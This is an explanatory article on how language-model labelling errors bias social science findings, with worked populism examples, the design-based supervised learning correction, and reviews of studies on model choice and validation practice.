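In tests on samples of 100, two models passed on the news summaries when the prompt included four labelled examples. With this result included, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets.

A model can pass even when its labels are poor. In one task, coders chose from 16 types of relation between two words, such as "shark" and "sharp". The two models that passed matched the majority label less than 40% of the time. They passed because the crowd workers agreed with each other on only a third of the word pairs. Another crowd worker would have done no better, but neither the models nor the crowd workers would have suited a researcher who needed accurate labels.

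A model can also fail when it performs fairly well. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of the chatbot conversations, while the experts agreed with each other 66% of the time. Each expert had judged only about 80 items on average, and most items had labels from just two experts. The failure may be due as much to the small amount of data as to GPT-4o.

Results also differed within datasets. All four models passed when coding the colours of skin lesions but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders. In the emotional support dataset, every model passed when judging whether a reply was sensitive, and every model failed on four of the other nine questions.

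Rare labels cause another problem. For one question about the news summaries, the majority score was 5 out of 5 in 89% of cases. A model that always answered 5 would tie with the people so often that it would pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to texts with rarer majority labels, so that the common label can't dominate the result. They also warn that researchers could make a model look good by comparing it with weak annotators. They recommend reporting how well the people agreed and, when agreement is low, using more texts and a margin of no more than 10 points.

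The test needs people who have labelled many of the same texts, but large projects often divide the texts among different people. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the test to such projects. It repeatedly draws texts and a fixed number of human labels for each, then replaces one of those labels with the model's. The model passes if agreement in the mixed group is not meaningfully lower than in the all-human group. About 100 texts are often enough. The GPT-3 study of partisan stereotypes added the model as an extra coder, but replacing a person makes the comparison fairer because the group stays the same size.

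Both tests treat the human coders' consensus as the best available guide to the right label. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical tasks, a model that always gave the majority label would score perfectly on their measure. A model that follows the codebook can therefore fail if most of the coders misread it in the same way.

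## What coding errors do to research findings, and how to correct them

Researchers usually label texts to answer a question, such as how common populist speeches are or whether one party gives more of them than another. A model can do well on kappa or the alternative annotator test and still lead to a wrong answer, because the answer depends on the direction of the errors and which texts they affect.

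### How 10% becomes 17%

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 speeches, and 1,000 of them (10%) are populist. A model finds 80% of the populist speeches and correctly labels 90% of the others as not populist.

| | Populist | Not populist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says yes | 800 | 900 | 1,700 |
| Model says no | 200 | 8,100 | 8,300 |

The model codes 8,900 speeches correctly, or 89%, but it labels 17% as populist. This estimate is too high because there are 900 false positives and only 200 misses, and the two would cancel out only if they were equal in number. False positives are more common because there are nine times as many non-populist speeches as populist ones. Kappa is 0.53, which is low enough to suggest a problem but doesn't show that the estimate is too high.

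The general formula is:

reported share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

This model would label 17% of the speeches as populist (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17), although only 10% are. If half of the speeches were populist, it would label 45% as populist, which is slightly too low. A researcher who tested the model on a balanced sample might therefore expect it to undercount populism slightly, but in the real archive it would overcount populism by 70%.

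Coding errors also distort comparisons. If the true share rose from 10% to 20% over a decade, the model's coding would show a rise from 17% to 24%, so a 10-point change would look like 7 points. Coding more speeches would make these estimates more precise but wouldn't correct the bias.

### Errors that depend on the speaker's party

In that example the model at least got the direction of the change right, but it may not if its error rates differ between the groups the researcher is comparing. Suppose that half of the speeches come from Party A and half from Party B, and that the model treats some of Party B's ordinary vocabulary as a sign of populism. It still finds 80% of the populist speeches in each party, but it correctly codes 95% of Party A's other speeches as not populist and only 85% of Party B's.

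| | Party A, true share | Party A, reported | Party B, true share | Party B, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real difference | 10% | 12.5% | 10% | 21.5% |
| Party A more populist | 13% | 14.8% | 7% | 19.6% |

In the first row, the model's errors create a 9-point gap between two identical parties, and in the second they reverse a real gap. The model's overall accuracy is about 89% in both cases. With 5,000 speeches from each party, both false findings would be highly statistically significant.

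Yang and Wang (2026) simulated the same problem in *Benchmark Illusion* with 10,000 patient records. Three coders had to identify patients who had a bad reaction to a drug, and the drug's true effect in the regression was 1.0. One made random errors. The other two were more accurate overall but missed many more reactions in one group of patients than in the other.

| Simulated coder | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
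|---|---|---|
| Errs at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions among treated patients, 1% among the rest | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions among treated patients, 30% among the rest | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate coder came closest to the true effect. The other two had almost the same accuracy as each other, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous.

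Yang and Wang then reanalysed two published studies. In one, a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 American first- and second-graders, trained raters had scored the children's essays, and the programme's estimated effect was 0.44. When eight language models scored the same essays with the same rubric, the estimates were all positive but smaller than the original, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. GPT-OSS-120B's scores correlated best with the human ones (0.73) but produced a fairly small estimate. The estimate closest to the original came from Gemma-3-27B, whose scores had a correlation of 0.65.

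In the other study, human coders had found that Russian state television tends to credit the country's officials with good economic news and blame bad news on outside forces. The same analysis confirmed this when it used some models' labels, but with other models' labels it suggested that officials were more likely to be blamed for bad news.

Coding errors don't always change a finding. Hudde and Taflinger's estimates about cross-party dating barely changed, whichever model or student did the coding. But a researcher can't tell from the agreement score alone whether errors have changed a finding.

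### Correcting the result with a random sample

Researchers can correct for these errors without finding a better model. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed a method called design-based supervised learning, or DSL. It has five steps:

1. The language model codes every text.
2. The researcher draws a random sample, in which each text has a known chance of selection, and people code it.
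3. A second, much simpler program learns from this sample to predict the human label from the model's label and other facts, such as the speaker's party. The researcher splits the texts into groups (Egami and colleagues used five) and predicts each group with a program trained on the others, so no text's own human label affects its prediction.
4. The researcher calculates a corrected value for every text.
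5. The regression uses the corrected values in place of the labels.

The formula for step 4 is:

corrected value = prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction)

R is 1 if a person coded the text and 0 if not, and π is the text's chance of being selected for human coding. If no one coded the text, the corrected value is the prediction. If someone did, the formula subtracts the prediction from the human label, multiplies the difference by 1/π, and adds the result to the prediction. If people code one text in ten, each coded text represents ten, so each error they find counts ten times.

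To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses the model's own label as the prediction, which skips step 3. Suppose people code 1,000 of the 10,000 speeches, so π is 0.1, and the sample is exactly representative of the archive. They find 20 populist speeches that the model missed and 90 false positives.

| Speech | Corrected value |
|---|---|
| Not coded by a person | The model's label, 0 or 1 |
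| Person and model agree | The shared label, 0 or 1 |
| Model missed it | 0 + (1 − 0) / 0.1 = 10 |
| False positive | 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1 = −9 |

The model's labels add up to 1,700. The 20 misses add 200 and the 90 false positives subtract 900, which leaves 1,000. Dividing by 10,000 speeches gives 10%, the true share. A value of 10 or −9 makes no sense as a label for one speech, but the values are right on average, which is enough for a regression.

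The method also removes the false gap between the parties. The random sample contains more false positives from Party B, so the correction lowers Party B's share by 11.5 points and Party A's by 2.5, bringing both to 10%.

An older and simpler correction uses the model's overall error rates. It subtracts the false positive rate from the reported share and divides by recall minus the false positive rate: (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10. This gives the right share for the archive as a whole, but applying the same rates to each party would give 3.6% for Party A and 16.4% for Party B, widening the false gap from 9 points to 13. The researcher would have to estimate separate error rates for each party, and for every other variable that might matter.

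### What the correction requires

DSL works even if the model's labels are badly biased, but only if the researcher controls which texts people code. Every text must have a known chance of selection greater than zero, though the chances can differ. For example, people could code a random 20% of the speeches that the model marked as populist and 5% of the rest. Each error in the first group would then count 5 times, and each error in the second would count 20 times. Coding the first 1,000 speeches in the file wouldn't be valid, and neither would using labels from another country's parliament.

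This requirement also rules out the common practice of keeping only texts on which the human coders agreed, as several of the studies described earlier did when scoring models. If a researcher dropped the disputed texts from the sample, those texts would in effect have no chance of getting a human label, and the correction would miss any errors the model makes on them.

DSL requires the whole archive to be available at the start, so that the researcher can sample from it. The original version also assumes that the coded variable, such as whether a speech is populist, is the outcome and not an explanatory variable. DSL corrects averages and regression results, so it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a particular speech is populist.

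Most importantly, DSL treats the human labels as correct. If the human coders overlooked a fifth of the populist speeches, the corrected share would be 8%. If the codebook didn't specify whether strikes are protests, the correction would reproduce whatever the coders assumed. Nakamura and colleagues object that such methods assume every text has a single right label, which is why they developed their bounds for ambiguous texts.

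The human coders also need to work without seeing the model's answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) found that giving people a model's suggestions to approve or change affects how often they use each label on subjective tasks. This can alter a study's conclusions even though a person has approved every label. If such labels were used in DSL, they would introduce some of the model's bias into the sample meant to correct it.

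### What it costs in precision

A corrected estimate is less certain than the model's labels make it appear, because it relies on the much smaller human sample to measure the errors. These are approximate 95% confidence intervals for the example with 10,000 speeches:

| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels only | 17% | 16.3% to 17.7% |
| 1,000 human labels only | 10% | 8.1% to 11.9% |
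| DSL, with the model's label as the prediction | 10% | 8.0% to 12.0% |
| DSL, with a trained prediction | 10% | 8.4% to 11.6% |

The narrowest interval is the only one that excludes the true value. Without step 3, adding the 10,000 model labels makes the estimate slightly worse than using the human labels alone. Only 47% of the speeches that the model marks as populist are populist, so a prediction of 1 for each is far too high. The trained program would predict 0.47 for these speeches and 0.02 for the others. With these predictions, the model's labels add as much information as about 390 extra human labels. This saves a useful amount of human coding, but much less than replacing the human coders would.

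Egami and colleagues tested DSL by estimating how common each label was in tasks from the study by Ziems and colleagues. They used labels from the open model FLAN-UL2 and only 100 human labels per task. "Typical error" in the table is the root mean squared error, in percentage points.

| | Misinformation | Emotion | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 78% | 70% | 40% |
| Intervals containing the truth, model only | 1% | 67% | 0% |
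| Intervals containing the truth, DSL | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| Typical error, model only | 9.2 | 2.9 | 24.8 |
| Typical error, human labels only | 5.0 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Typical error, DSL | 4.3 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, and only DSL and the human labels alone came close to that on all three tasks. On empathy, where the model was little better than guessing, its labels neither improved nor worsened the corrected estimate. On emotion, the uncorrected labels had the smallest typical error because the model's mistakes largely cancelled out. A researcher could not have known this without human labels, and the confidence intervals would still have been much too narrow.

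In a regression on congressional bills, DSL's typical error was 14% lower than that of human labels alone when GPT-3 coded the bills with no examples, and 31% lower when it coded them with five. Better model labels make the correction more precise, but it is valid even when the labels are poor.

*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) found similar results when estimating how much Republican and Democratic legislators differ in the incivility of their tweets. It simulated a researcher who hand-codes only 10% or 20% of the tweets. The corrected estimates were close to the benchmark for every model, but less precise.

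### How often the choice of model or prompt changes the conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often uncorrected labels lead to wrong conclusions. The idea comes from "p-hacking", in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until a result becomes statistically significant. A researcher can get the same effect by changing the model or prompt that produces the labels. A researcher can also reach a wrong conclusion by accident, after making a single reasonable choice of model or prompt.

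They took 37 coding tasks from 21 datasets, including British party manifestos, and had 18 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families do each one with five to seven prompts. This produced 13 million labels, which they used to test 2,361 hypotheses. Each hypothesis compared two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. They counted a conclusion as correct if the model's labels gave the same result as the human labels on whether the difference was significant at the 5% level and, if so, on its direction.

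| | False findings | Missed findings | Reversed findings | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover the rest. The overall risk gives both groups equal weight. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by 41% on average.

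Deliberate manipulation was easy. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. For 68% of the real differences, some combination produced a significant result in the opposite direction. Some false findings are to be expected with around 90 or more combinations to choose from, but they were still possible for 70% of the hypotheses when Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models. They recommend that researchers choose their models and prompts before the analysis, register those choices publicly, and report results from all of them.

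More accurate labels reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but didn't remove it. On one task, a model had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. High agreement between human coders didn't predict a low risk. Once accuracy and task were taken into account, using examples or a longer prompt made almost no difference to the risk, although a prompt that improves accuracy helps indirectly.

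These figures probably make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the model's labels give 0.051, that counts as a wrong conclusion, although the two results are practically the same. Errors were most common near the cutoff, but they also occurred well away from it. The study also treats the human labels as error-free, so it can't show how often a second team of human coders would have reached a different conclusion. The models are now more than a year old. Larger models did better, but the gains were small beyond about 30 billion parameters.

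### Which corrections helped

Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of combining model labels with between 25 and 1,000 human ones. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without any correction, left the rate of false findings at 30% to 38%. DSL reduced it a great deal, as did confidence-driven inference, a related method introduced in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2025). This method uses the model's stated confidence to select more of the texts that the model has probably got wrong for people to label, then adjusts for the uneven sampling. With 100 human labels, it brought the rate down to about the 5% that the significance test is meant to allow.

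Both methods missed far more real differences than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. This is mostly because an accurate margin of error is wide when there are few human labels. Suppose that 13% of Party A's speeches and 7% of Party B's are populist. With 50 human labels per party, the standard error of the gap is about 6 points, as large as the gap, so a researcher would usually miss it. With 500 per party, the standard error is about 2 points and the gap is easy to detect.

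Baumann and colleagues found that with 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model. This seems to contradict Egami and colleagues, who found that DSL improved on human labels alone, but those improvements were modest and depended on the quality of the model's labels. The studies also used different measures. Egami and colleagues measured the size of the error, while Baumann and colleagues checked which side of a cutoff the result fell on. Baumann and colleagues also found that adding a strong model's labels could reduce the overall risk when researchers had only a few dozen human labels.

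Choosing the model that did best on the human-coded sample lowered the risk by only about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

### Fourteen political science studies with other models' labels

Eddie Yang and three colleagues recoded the texts from 14 political science studies with 15 language models and reran the original analyses. Yang (2025) reported that the estimates varied widely and often changed the original conclusions. According to published reading notes, *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*, the estimate differed from the original in sign or significance 37% of the time. In some cases, models given the same prompt and texts produced estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

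The notes also give the standard deviation of the estimates as 1.9 times their average. If the estimates followed a bell curve, about 30% would have the opposite sign to the average. This ratio can be large just because the average effect is close to zero, so the 37% is easier to interpret.

Agreement with the original labels was low, with alphas between 0.12 and 0.41. But some of those labels came from trained classifiers, not people, so some mismatches may have been the classifiers' mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues found much better agreement when they compared models with people who had the same written rules. The changed conclusions are still just as worrying, because the models also disagreed with each other, with alphas between 0.16 and 0.69, so two researchers who chose different models could publish opposite findings from the same texts.

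Yang also found that DSL reduced bias, but it took 600 to 1,000 or more human labels for the benefit to outweigh the loss of precision. Egami and colleagues got useful results with 100, but they were estimating how common a label was, and regressions on small effects need more human labels.

### How often published studies check their labels

In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers published in eight leading social science journals between 2022 and late 2025. They found 27 that used a language model to measure a social concept. These papers contained 50 separate measurement tasks, all but three of which involved coding or annotating data.

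| How the researchers checked the model's output | Tasks | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Compared it with human data | 30 of 50 | 16 of 27 |
| Compared it with another computer method | 16 of 50 | 12 of 27 |
| Reported no check at all | 8 of 50 | 6 of 27 |

The rows overlap because some researchers used both kinds of comparison and some checked one task but not another. In one paper, a model coded headlines for four concepts, and the researchers checked only the concept most important to their argument. Five of the eight unchecked tasks supplied data for a paper's main analysis.

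Comparing a model with other software is useful only if the other software is accurate. Seven papers used ready-made tools, such as word-counting dictionaries, as the standard, and five of those papers didn't test the tools on their own texts.

Many of the comparisons with human data were weak too. Researchers most often reported percent agreement or a correlation, and neither would reveal the errors in the populism example. One check covered 50 of 68,000 posts. If a model gets 45 of 50 right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. If one post in ten has the label, the sample contains about five labelled posts, too few to estimate how many the model misses.

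Desai and colleagues also point to errors from missing texts, which a comparison of labels can overlook. Models sometimes refuse to code a text, or a company's content filter blocks it, and researchers may then drop it. If the filter blocks more of one party's speeches than the other's, a comparison of the remaining speeches will be biased even if every label is correct.

A researcher who checks a model against human labels already has most of what DSL requires. If the hand-coded texts are a random sample from the full archive, the researcher can use the same labels to measure the model's accuracy and correct the final estimate. Fifty labels would leave a margin of error of about 8 percentage points around a true share of 10%, so the sample would usually need to be much larger than the one in that study.
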